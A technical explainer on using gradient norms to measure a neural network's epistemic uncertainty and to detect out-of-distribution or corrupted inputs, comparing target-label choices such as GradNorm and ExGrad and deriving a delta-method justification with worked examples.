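# Gradients as a measure of what a neural network does not know, and their use in detecting corrupted data

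## Uncertainty, output confidence and gradients

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. It does so for any input, including a photograph obscured by fog or one of an object that is not on the list. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates how much each prediction can be trusted, so that doubtful ones can go to a person or a second system instead.

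One family of methods uses gradients to estimate what a network does not know. Wang and Ji (2024) argue in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks* that if a network lacks knowledge about an input, its parameters (the numbers set by training) would need to change a lot to represent that input well. The gradient indicates the size of this change, so a large gradient should mean that the network has learnt little about the input.

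### From an input to a probability

All layers of a classifier except the last serve to turn the input into a list of numbers, the feature vector h. For an image these numbers might reflect fur, edges or wheels, although nobody chooses them by hand. The last layer holds a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for every class k, and computes from them one score per class, the logit:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

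Logits can take any value. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a network's logits for the classes dog, cat and horse are 2, 1 and 0, softmax converts them to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying all three logits by ten would raise the probability of dog to 0.99995 without changing the order of the classes.

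Any score computed from these probabilities alone is a form of output confidence. The simplest is the highest probability. Another is the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where a low value means high confidence. The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely.

Training sets the parameters, written θ as a whole. It starts from random values and a collection of examples with known labels. For each example the training program computes a loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where y is the correct label. In the case above the loss is 0.41 if the animal is a dog and 2.41 if it is a horse. The program then works out the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter. Together these derivatives form the parameter gradient, which points in the direction where the loss L rises fastest, and a small step the other way lowers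 it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Here η is a small number that sets the length of the step. Over thousands of steps, the network assigns higher probability to the correct labels of the training examples, the loss falls, and the gradients tend to shrink. A new input comes without a correct label, so computing its gradient requires an artificial label, called the target label.

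### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty is usually divided into two kinds, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data would not remove it. Even the best model of a fair coin toss can only give a probability for each outcome. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about the coin, but they could look the word up in a dictionary.

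A classifier's epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true probability of each label for a given input. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, points out that someone who knew those probabilities would have no epistemic uncertainty, even if several classes remained possible. For example, suppose half of all readers take a smudged digit for a 1 and half for a 7. A network that gives 50% to each may have learned the true probabilities. But a network whose training data contained no smudged digits could give the same output, so the output alone does not distinguish the two cases.

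*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that the uncertainty in a coin toss becomes epistemic for anyone who knows the coin's full physical state, so the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model and the available measurements.

Collecting more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two regions of inputs. All training examples come from region A, where the labels are random. In region B, a single hidden fact determines the label. By the standard measure, all of the uncertainty in B is epistemic. One labelled example from B would remove it, but even a million more examples from A would not reduce it. Similarly, a network trained only on daylight photographs needs photographs taken in the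 dark, not more daylight ones, to reduce its uncertainty at night.

### Disagreement among possible networks

Training produces one setting of the parameters, but many other settings would fit the training data about as well. The Bayesian approach weights each setting by how plausible it is given the training data, using a probability distribution called the posterior. Plausible settings tend to give similar predictions for inputs that resemble the training data, because the data constrain them there, but their predictions can differ for other inputs. Epistemic uncertainty about an input is the extent to which these predictions differ.

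Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, express this as a sum of variances. Let p be the probability that one parameter setting gives to some class, and let $\bar p$ be the average of p over the posterior. Then

$$\underbrace{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\,p(1-p)\,]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\,p\,]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

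A posterior with only two equally plausible settings is enough to see how the sum works:

| Input | p in setting 1 | p in setting 2 | Average | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged digit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar symbol | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

Both rows have the same average prediction and the same total, and only the spread between the settings separates ignorance from ambiguity. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) uses the more common version of this split, in which the epistemic part, called mutual information, is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

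Disagreement between models is one of several definitions of epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner that has ruled out all models except two, one of which gives a class probability 0 and the other probability 1. Defined as disagreement, the learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum. Researchers who define it by the number of remaining models would call it close to zero, and those who define it by distance from the training data would need to know how many training examples lie near the input. Wang and Ji, like Grünefeld and colleagues, start from disagreement when they derive their gradient scores, which are computed from gradients and used to rank inputs by uncertainty.

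Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a modern network, so practitioners approximate it. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed the deep ensemble in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. It requires training several networks from different random starts, five by default. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani (2015) presented in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, requires a network trained with dropout (randomly switching off units) and repeated passes through it for every prediction. The Laplace approximation fits a bell-shaped distribution around the trained parameters, using the training data and an estimate of the second derivatives of the loss.

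These requirements are hard to meet for large language models. As Grünefeld and colleagues note, the training data are typically unavailable even for models described as open, and few users could afford to train such a model once, let alone five times. A method that works on a single trained network without modification is therefore appealing. Their gradient score takes one forward and one backward pass.

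The methods that need more computation are not a fully reliable measure of uncertainty either. Young proves that the disagreement among the members of an ensemble can shrink to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. When the networks fit a fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement reflects the scale of their random starting values, which the person training them chooses.

### When a high probability misleads

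Every prediction comes with an output confidence, so using it requires no extra computation. Training with cross-entropy also gives some reason to trust it. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues explain, that the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. But training averages the loss over the training data, so it does little to constrain the probabilities for inputs far from that data.

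Gal and Ghahramani sketched a two-class model that assigns a point well outside the training data to one class with probability 1. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that such high confidence is the rule for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. From then on, the gaps between the leading logit and the others grow linearly with α, so the probability that softmax gives the leading class tends to 1.

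The theorem holds for almost every input, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by a constant, does not help because a larger α cancels the constant.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so they tested the effect by experiment. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they had to scale random noise up by a median factor of 8.1 to reach 99.9% confidence. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, the confidence still exceeded 95% in 99.9% of cases.

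The failure is milder on less extreme inputs. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured the average top probability of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. It was 97.98% on CIFAR-10 test images, 87.45% on uniform noise and 84.22% on photographs of house numbers. House numbers belong to none of the ten classes, so 84% is far too high, but it is still lower than the 98% on test images. Output confidence therefore carries some information about unfamiliar inputs, and a gradient score is worth computing only if it improves on that.

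*ADS-C* (2026) reports a median top probability above 0.99999 for another CIFAR-10 classifier, so the top probabilities of at least half the inputs differ by less than 0.00001.

Researchers disagree about the main cause of this problem. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) summarises work by Pearce and colleagues (2021), who attribute it more to overlap than to extrapolation. Overlap occurs when a network maps an unfamiliar input to nearly the same feature vector h as a familiar one. No score that depends on the input only through h can then separate the two. The same limit applies to last-layer gradients computed with a fixed target label.

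It is not settled how much uncertainty the softmax output fails to capture. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) cites the view of van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) that the softmax distribution reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty. Experiments reviewed by Kirchhof and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate in practice. Across a wide range of methods, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty ranked inputs very similarly, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, and the aleatoric estimates were about as good at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the epistemic ones.

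Some remedies for overconfidence change the network, so they do not suit a user who has to leave a trained network unchanged. Tang and colleagues trained on artificial, ambiguous images and lowered average confidence on house numbers to 13.18%, while the error on normal test images rose from 5.79% to 7.52%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class that provably comes to dominate the original classes far from the data.

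### Abnormal data and how to score a detector

Abnormal data includes corrupted inputs and out-of-distribution inputs. A corrupted input is of a familiar kind but has been degraded by noise, blur, weather or a sensor fault. For a network that tells dogs from cats, a photograph of a dog in fog is corrupted, but it still has a correct answer, and the network may well find it. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data. A photograph of a tractor is out-of-distribution for this network because it belongs to an unknown class, so neither "dog" nor "cat" would be right.

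A corrupted training example, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat" or a damaged image file, has already influenced the network's parameters. A network trained for long enough may have fitted the wrong label, so its loss on that example can be as small as on any other. A method's success with tractors is therefore weak evidence that it will work on fog or wrong labels.

Researchers usually report two numbers for a detector. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector scores a random abnormal input higher than a random normal one, so 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. FPR95 is the share of abnormal inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better.

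Suppose 20 normal inputs have the uncertainty scores 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and five abnormal inputs have the scores 12.5, 17.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. Of the 100 possible pairs of one normal and one abnormal input, the abnormal input has the higher score in 12 + 17 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 87, so the AUROC is 87%. Accepting 95% of the normal inputs requires a threshold that accepts every score up to 19. That threshold also accepts three of the five abnormal inputs, so the FPR95 is 60%.

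A detector can thus have a respectable AUROC and still miss most abnormal inputs at a practical threshold. When Hein and colleagues used output confidence to separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, the AUROC was 85.0% and the FPR95 was 78.3%. Researchers working on language models often use AUROC slightly differently, with wrong answers in place of abnormal inputs and right answers in place of normal ones.

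## Computing a gradient when the correct label is unknown

Researchers have proposed four main target labels for inputs whose correct label is unknown: the class the network predicts, a label with every class switched on, a label that divides the probability evenly among the classes, and an average over all possible labels weighted by the network's probabilities. The choice determines whether a large gradient indicates a familiar or an unfamiliar input.

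### How the target label enters the gradient

Let the target label be a list q of probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. If the target is a single class, q is 1 for that class and 0 for all others. The cross-entropy between the target and the prediction p is

$$L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_k q_k z_k$$

The second form comes from inserting the softmax formula for $p_k$. The derivative of its first term with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k$, and the derivative of the sum after it is $q_k$, so

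$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k$$

If the animal classifier's logits are 2, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and horse, and the target is cat, the three derivatives are 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09. A training step on this target would lower the dog and horse logits and raise the cat logit.

Getting from the logits to the parameters requires the Jacobian J, a table with one row per class and one column per parameter. Each entry is the derivative of one logit with respect to one parameter. By the chain rule, the parameter gradient is

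$$\nabla_\theta L = J^{\top}(p - q)$$

The Jacobian depends on the input and the network but not on the target. The target affects the gradient only through p − q, the difference between the prediction and the target. If the two are equal, the gradient is zero for every input, so a useful target has to differ from the network's prediction.

The Jacobian of the last layer is simple. Since $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, the derivative of $z_k$ with respect to the weights $w_k$ is the feature vector h, and the weights of the other classes have no effect on $z_k$. The gradient for $w_k$ is then $(p_k - q_k)\,h$. The L1 norm of a list of numbers is the sum of their absolute values, and for the last-layer weights W it splits into a product:

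$$\|\nabla_W L\|_1 = \|p - q\|_1 \cdot \|h\|_1$$

The output factor $\|p-q\|_1$ measures how far the prediction is from the target, and the feature factor $\|h\|_1$ measures how strongly the input activates the features. Including the offsets $b_k$ would only append a constant 1 to the list $h$. Both factors are available after a forward pass, so computing this norm doesn't require a backward pass.

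### The predicted class as the label

Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018), in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, treated the network's own prediction as if it were correct. The loss is then $-\log p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the highest predicted probability. They reasoned that a large gradient indicates that the network would need major re-learning if its prediction were true, and interpreted this "re-learning stress" as uncertainty.

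With this target, the difference p − q is $p_{\max} - 1$ for the predicted class and $p_k$ for each of the others. The absolute values add up to $2(1 - p_{\max})$, so the last-layer norm is

$$2\,(1 - p_{\max})\,\|h\|_1$$

The norm is therefore a measure of output confidence multiplied by the feature factor. In earlier layers the Jacobian is more complicated, but the gradient still shrinks with p − q as the highest probability approaches 1. If a network classifies noise with 99.9% confidence, as Hein and colleagues observed, its gradient on that noise will be small unless the Jacobian is large enough to compensate.

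Oberdiek and colleagues tested the idea on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters. They trained small networks, each with three convolutional layers and a softmax layer, on 60,000 digits and tested them on 200,000 others, repeating this with ten random splits of the data. The first task was to tell correctly classified digits from misclassified ones. The second was to tell correctly classified digits from inputs with no correct class: handwritten letters, greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, and random noise. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent.

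| Score | Misclassified digits | Letters | Photographs | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 97.82 | 87.62 | 99.13 | 92.95 |
| Entropy | 97.74 | 88.44 | 99.42 | 93.52 |
| Euclidean norm of the gradient | 97.78 | 87.27 | 98.34 | 91.05 |
| Entropy and gradient measures combined | 97.75 | 89.34 | 99.23 | 93.86 |

The gradient norm was as good as the highest probability at finding misclassified digits and slightly worse on the other three tasks. This is unsurprising, because the highest probability largely determines the norm in the formula for the last layer.

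The last row of the table comes from a logistic regression that Oberdiek and colleagues fitted to the entropy and several summaries of each layer's gradient, such as its norm, minimum and maximum. On letters, it scored 0.9 percentage points higher than entropy alone, well beyond the standard error of about 0.2 points. On noise, it scored 0.3 points higher, which is less than the standard errors of 1 to 2 points.

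They also trained a small neural network on the same measurements. Trained only on digits, it reached an AUROC of 80.6% across five kinds of unfamiliar input, compared with 96.0% for entropy. Adding 200 examples each of uniform noise, photographs and characters from other alphabets to the training data raised its AUROC to 96.6%, but these were three of the five kinds of input in the test. Of the two kinds it had not seen in training, it beat entropy on normally distributed noise (98.2% against 94.4%) but not on printed letters (94.9% against 95.4%).

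Some methods still use the predicted class as the target. *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026) does so to compute gradients for choosing which unlabelled examples to send to human annotators. However, the prediction may be wrong. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024), which uses gradient norms to estimate a classifier's accuracy on an unlabelled dataset, treats predicted labels with a probability below 0.5 as unreliable because they are more likely to be wrong than right. In its experiments, random labels improved the estimates under natural shifts in the data, possibly because wrong predicted labels make the gradient imprecise.

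### A uniform label

GradNorm avoids picking a class. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, gave each of the C classes a target probability of 1/C. They describe their loss as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the uniform distribution and the prediction. It differs from the cross-entropy only by a constant, so the gradient is the same. It is also the average of the C gradients that one would get by trying every class as the label in turn. By default they take the L1 norm at the last layer, which gives

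$$\|h\|_1 \sum_{k=1}^{C} \left| p_k - \tfrac{1}{C} \right|$$

The output factor is zero if the prediction is uniform and grows as the prediction becomes more confident. If only the leading class has a probability above 1/C, the factor equals $2(p_{\max} - 1/C)$. With the predicted class as the target, it was $2(1 - p_{\max})$. These two expressions add up to a constant, so in this case the two factors contain the same information about the output, but one rises as the other falls.

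Huang and colleagues expect larger gradients for familiar inputs because training concentrates the prediction for such an input on one class, which moves it away from the uniform target. An unfamiliar input should give a flatter prediction, closer to the target, and so a smaller gradient.

They tested both targets on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Familiar images had larger gradients than unfamiliar ones with the uniform target, but smaller gradients with the predicted class. The gradient sizes of the two groups also overlapped much more with the predicted class. On SUN, a collection of scene photographs, the FPR95 was 48 percentage points higher with the predicted class than with the uniform target.

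If the two output factors carry nearly the same information, the feature factor has to account for much of this gap. Huang and colleagues found that familiar images also tended to have larger feature vectors. Under the uniform target, a familiar image therefore has large output and feature factors, and their product separates familiar from unfamiliar images better than either factor does alone. When the target is the predicted class, the familiar image's output factor is small, which partly cancels the effect of its large feature factor.

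### Averaging over the possible labels

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, proposed ExGrad, which also considers every class but changes two things. It takes the norm of each class's gradient before averaging, and it weights each class by the probability that the network gives it. If class k is the label, the entry of p − q for that class has absolute value $1 - p_k$, and the other entries also add up to $1 - p_k$. The last-layer norm for this label is therefore $2(1-p_k)\|h\|_1$, and the weighted average is

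$$2\,\|h\|_1 \sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k\,(1 - p_k)$$

Each term $p_k(1-p_k)$ is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability $p_k$. For a single setting of the parameters, this is the aleatoric term in the variance split that Grünefeld and colleagues use. The output factor of ExGrad therefore measures the uncertainty in one network's prediction, not the disagreement among possible networks.

The order of the two operations matters. Averaging the gradients themselves, weighted by the network's probabilities, gives zero for every input, because the average target is p and the difference p − p is zero. Igoe and colleagues nevertheless report an average AUROC of 74% for a score written this way. The score's ranking of inputs must come from rounding errors or from a difference between the formula and the code.

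Averaging the norms over all classes with equal weight does not help either, because the values $1 - p_k$ always add up to C − 1. This makes the output factor constant, so the last-layer score depends only on the feature vector.

### Three inputs under three targets

The choice of target matters a great deal, as an example with three classes shows. Suppose a classifier is confident about one input, with predicted probabilities p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), and undecided about a second, with p = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). Both inputs have feature vectors with an L1 norm of 10. A third input gives the same prediction as the first, but its feature vector has an L1 norm of 6.

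| Input | Output p | $\|h\|_1$ | Uniform target | Predicted class | ExGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 10 | 11.3 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Undecided | (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | 10 | 1.7 | 12.0 | 13.1 |
| Confident, weak features | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 6 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

For the confident input and the uniform target, the differences from 1/3 are 0.57, 0.25 and 0.31. They add up to 1.13, and multiplying by 10 gives 11.3. With the predicted class as the target, the differences are 0.10, 0.08 and 0.02. They add up to 0.20, and multiplying by 10 gives 2.0. For ExGrad, the three variances add up to 0.183, and 2 × 10 × 0.183 is 3.7.

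If confidence is a sign of familiarity, a large gradient norm indicates a familiar input under the uniform target and an unfamiliar input under the other two. A user who applied GradNorm but treated large values as a warning would reject the input with the confident prediction and accept the one with the uncertain prediction.

No score based on the probabilities alone can separate the first input from the third. The gradient norms can, but which input looks more familiar depends on how the norm is computed. With the uniform target, the norm falls from 11.3 for the first input to 6.8 for the third, which has weak features, so the third looks less familiar. The norm also falls with the predicted class (from 2.0 to 1.2) and with ExGrad (from 3.7 to 2.2), but smaller values mean more familiar for these two scores, so the third looks more familiar. If unfamiliar inputs produce weaker features,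 as they did in the ImageNet experiment, only the uniform target ranks the two inputs correctly.

The feature factor matters most when a network is nearly always confident. In the CIFAR-10 classifier with a median top probability above 0.99999, the output factor for a uniform target is within 0.00002 of its maximum for at least half the inputs. GradNorm would rank these inputs almost entirely by the size of h.

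But unfamiliar inputs do not always have weaker features. In *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) applied GradNorm to two networks trained on photographs of house numbers. With the ResNet architecture, GradNorm separated house numbers from six other sets of images with an AUROC of 97% to 98%. With the DenseNet architecture, the AUROC on the same six sets was 38% to 42%. This is worse than chance, so the unfamiliar images tended to have larger gradients. Using the DenseNet's highest output probability as the score still gave an AUROC of 91% to 95%, so that probability tended to be higher for familiar images, as expected. If the GradNorm score came from the last layer, as it normally does, the feature factor must have caused the reversal.

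Researchers disagree about what to expect from a uniform label. In *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, Maag and Riedlinger (2023) computed gradients for every pixel of a street scene, first with the predicted class as the label and then with a uniform label. They expected large gradients on unknown objects in both cases. For the uniform label, they argued that the gradient is the average over all classes, which should be large if every class is about equally unlikely.

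The worked example shows the gap in this argument. For the undecided input, the gradients for the three possible labels have norms of 12, 13 and 15, but they point in different directions and largely cancel, so the norm of their average is only 1.7. Maag and Riedlinger's printed last-layer formula also has $p_k(1 - q_k)$ instead of $p_k - q_k$, the derivative of softmax cross-entropy. When the label and the prediction are both uniform, the true gradient is zero but their expression is not. Scores computed from their formula therefore cannot show which sign is right for GradNorm.

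Later papers cite opposite findings together. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025), a paper on out-of-distribution detection, cites Mu and colleagues, who found larger and more erratic gradients for out-of-distribution inputs. The same paragraph cites GradNorm, which found larger gradients for in-distribution inputs.

### Every class switched on

The remaining target label, used by Lee and AlRegib (2020) in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, has a 1 for every class. It is older than GradNorm's label and resembles it, but Lee and AlRegib expected the opposite result. They call any label with several classes or none a confounding label, because the network never saw such a label in training.

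Lee and AlRegib explain their expectation with the example of a classifier trained only on dogs and horses that receives an input with the label "car". If the input is familiar, the network already has the features to represent it and only needs to connect them to the strange label. If the input is unfamiliar, the network also has to learn new features, so the required change should be larger. To capture changes in the features, they collect the squared Euclidean norm of the gradient for every set of weights and offsets in the network, not only those in the last layer.

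The argument behind GradNorm depends on how far the prediction is from uniform, not on whether the network would need new features. Igoe and colleagues point out that the two intuitions conflict, and state that both methods nevertheless use the same loss, the cross-entropy with a uniform target. If so, one of the two expectations must be wrong for any given network and data.

The formula that Lee and AlRegib give is not the softmax cross-entropy, however. It is the binary cross-entropy, which treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question:

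$$L = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \left[\, y_k \log \hat y_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-\hat y_k) \,\right]$$

Here $y_k$ is the label and $\hat y_k$ the predicted probability. If every $y_k$ is 1, the second term disappears and the loss becomes $-\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \log \hat y_k$. Whether this equals GradNorm's loss depends on how one computes $\hat y_k$, which Lee and AlRegib do not specify. If $\hat y_k$ is the softmax probability, the two losses have the same gradient and Igoe and colleagues are right.

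The other possibility is the sigmoid function, $\hat y_k = 1/(1+e^{-z_k})$, which converts each logit into a probability independently. This reading is more likely, because Lee and AlRegib describe the loss as being between the logits and the label, and the usual binary cross-entropy for logits applies a sigmoid. Lee and colleagues describe the loss the same way in the follow-up, although they trained their classifiers with ordinary cross-entropy.

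Under the sigmoid reading the gradient behaves differently. For a single yes-or-no question, the derivative with respect to the logit is the predicted probability minus the label, as *Mixed Pseudo Labels for Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2023) states. With every class switched on, the last-layer norm is therefore

$$\|h\|_1 \cdot \frac{1}{C}\sum_k (1 - \hat y_k)$$

This is small when all logits are high and large when all are low. Adding the same number to every logit changes the sigmoid outputs but not the softmax outputs, which depend only on the differences between logits.

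The confident input in the table has logits of 2.08, −0.35 and −1.73, and the undecided one has logits of 0.20, 0.07 and −0.27. Both sets sum to zero. If h has norm 10, switching on every class gives gradient norms of 5.2 for the confident input and 5.0 for the undecided one, compared with 11.3 and 1.7 for the uniform target. Adding 3 to every logit of the confident input leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers its gradient norm from 5.2 to 1.0.

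With the changed loss, GradNorm's argument for expecting smaller gradients from unfamiliar inputs therefore no longer applies. But the change alone does not make those gradients larger. For that, unfamiliar inputs would need lower logits overall, larger feature vectors or a larger Jacobian in the earlier layers. Ordinary cross-entropy training does not directly control the overall level of the logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the loss unchanged.

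Lee and AlRegib found larger gradients for unfamiliar inputs. They trained a ResNet on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared MNIST test digits with house numbers and several collections of photographs. The gradients were clearly smaller for the MNIST digits, while the loss values overlapped. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of increasing variety. The gap was widest for the network trained on MNIST and narrower for those trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They attribute the narrower gap to the richer features that a network learns from more varied data.

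Part of the MNIST result may have a simpler explanation. The gradient of a layer's weights scales with the layer's input activations. MNIST images are mostly black, so a photograph may produce larger gradients in the first layers because more of its pixels are bright.

The disagreement about the sign most likely comes from the loss, since neither the choice of layers nor the training data explains it. When Huang and colleagues computed uniform-target gradients for all parameters of their ImageNet classifier, or only for its first block of layers, familiar images still tended to have larger gradients. Igoe and colleagues applied GradNorm, which treats inputs with larger gradients as familiar, to all parameters of a network trained on MNIST. It separated digits from house numbers with an AUROC of 91% and from CIFAR-10 photographs with 81%, so the sign on MNIST was the opposite of what Lee and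 AlRegib had found. These two studies also used different networks and different norms, which may have contributed to the difference.

Lee and AlRegib's detection results do not depend on the sign. They train a small classifier on the norms from all layers, using both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and it can learn either direction. This may also be why the exact label mattered little when Lee and colleagues varied it for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Switching on only the one to five most probable classes gave an AUROC of about 99.8% on house numbers, compared with 99.9% for all classes. On STL10, a set of photographs much closer to the training data, this lowered the AUROC from 74.9% to between 70.4% and 71.0%.

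## Why the size of a gradient might measure epistemic uncertainty

Oberdiek and colleagues interpreted a large gradient as re-learning stress, and Lee and AlRegib as a sign of missing features. Neither idea explains why the size of a gradient should match the disagreement among plausible networks, which is the Bayesian definition of epistemic uncertainty. The delta method connects gradient size to this disagreement, under assumptions that can fail.

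### The delta method

Let θ* be the trained parameters and $p_c(\theta)$ the probability of class c for a fixed input. If all plausible parameter settings lie close to θ*, a first-order Taylor expansion describes how the probability changes from one setting to another:

$$p_c(\theta) \approx p_c(\theta^*) + g^{\top}(\theta - \theta^*), \qquad g = \nabla_\theta\, p_c(\theta^*)$$

The epistemic uncertainty is the variance of $p_c$ over the posterior. In the expansion only θ varies. The terms $p_c(\theta^*)$ and $g^{\top}\theta^*$ are constants, and constants do not affect a variance, so

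$$\mathrm{Var}[p_c(\theta)] \approx \mathrm{Var}[g^{\top}\theta] = \sum_i \sum_j g_i\, g_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_i,\theta_j) = g^{\top}\Sigma\, g$$

The covariance matrix Σ has the variance of each parameter on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* (Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues, 2019) describes the delta method's uncertainty estimate as a combination of parameter sensitivity (the gradient) and parameter uncertainty (Σ). A prediction is uncertain if it depends strongly on parameters that the training data did not determine.

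*General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2025) traces the method to Lambert in 1765 and Gauss in 1823. One of its choices for Σ is $F^{-1}/N$, where N is the number of training examples and F is the Fisher information matrix. F measures how strongly the predicted probabilities change when the parameters change, averaged over the data. A parameter that affects the predictions for many training examples gets a small variance, and all variances shrink as N grows.

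This gradient needs no target label, because it is the derivative of a probability, not of a loss. By the chain rule, $\nabla p_c = p_c \nabla \log p_c$, which is the gradient of the loss for label c multiplied by $-p_c$. ExGrad, the average gradient norm over all labels weighted by their probabilities, therefore equals $\sum_c \|\nabla p_c\|$. If all parameters are equally uncertain and uncorrelated, and the norm is Euclidean, each term of this sum is proportional to the delta method's standard deviation for one class.

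The covariance matrix Σ is hard to estimate and store. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so its full covariance matrix has about $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ entries and would take up roughly 500 terabytes. Estimating it also requires training data.

### What isotropy leaves out

Grünefeld and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming an isotropic covariance, $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$. Every parameter then has the same variance σ² and no two parameters are correlated. The estimate becomes

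$$g^{\top}\Sigma\, g = \sigma^2 \|g\|^2$$

The unknown σ² does not affect the ranking of inputs by one network, so it can be set to 1. Its value matters when comparing two networks or judging whether an input's epistemic uncertainty is larger than its aleatoric uncertainty.

To see when the assumption is harmless, suppose a model has two uncorrelated parameters, and the gradient is (0.2, 0.1) for input A and (0.1, 0.3) for input B.

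| Variances of the two parameters | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (isotropic) | 0.050 | 0.100 | B |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.022 | B |
| 0.4 and 0.02 | 0.0162 | 0.0058 | A |

With variances of 0.4 and 0.2, the isotropy assumption is false but still ranks the two inputs correctly. With 0.4 and 0.02, it ranks them in the wrong order. Such variances would arise if many training examples depended on the second parameter and few on the first. The prediction for B depends strongly on a parameter that the data determine precisely, so its gradient is long but its uncertainty is small. For these two inputs, the ranking is wrong whenever the first variance is more than about 2.7 times the second.

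### The case for isotropy

Grünefeld and colleagues accept that isotropy is a strong assumption but argue that the alternatives are worse. When a language model's training data is unavailable, Σ has to be estimated from proxy data, meaning other text that resembles the training data. Parameters the proxy text activates appear well determined, and the rest appear uncertain. The resulting uncertainty estimates are too low on topics the proxy covers, regardless of what the model has learned.

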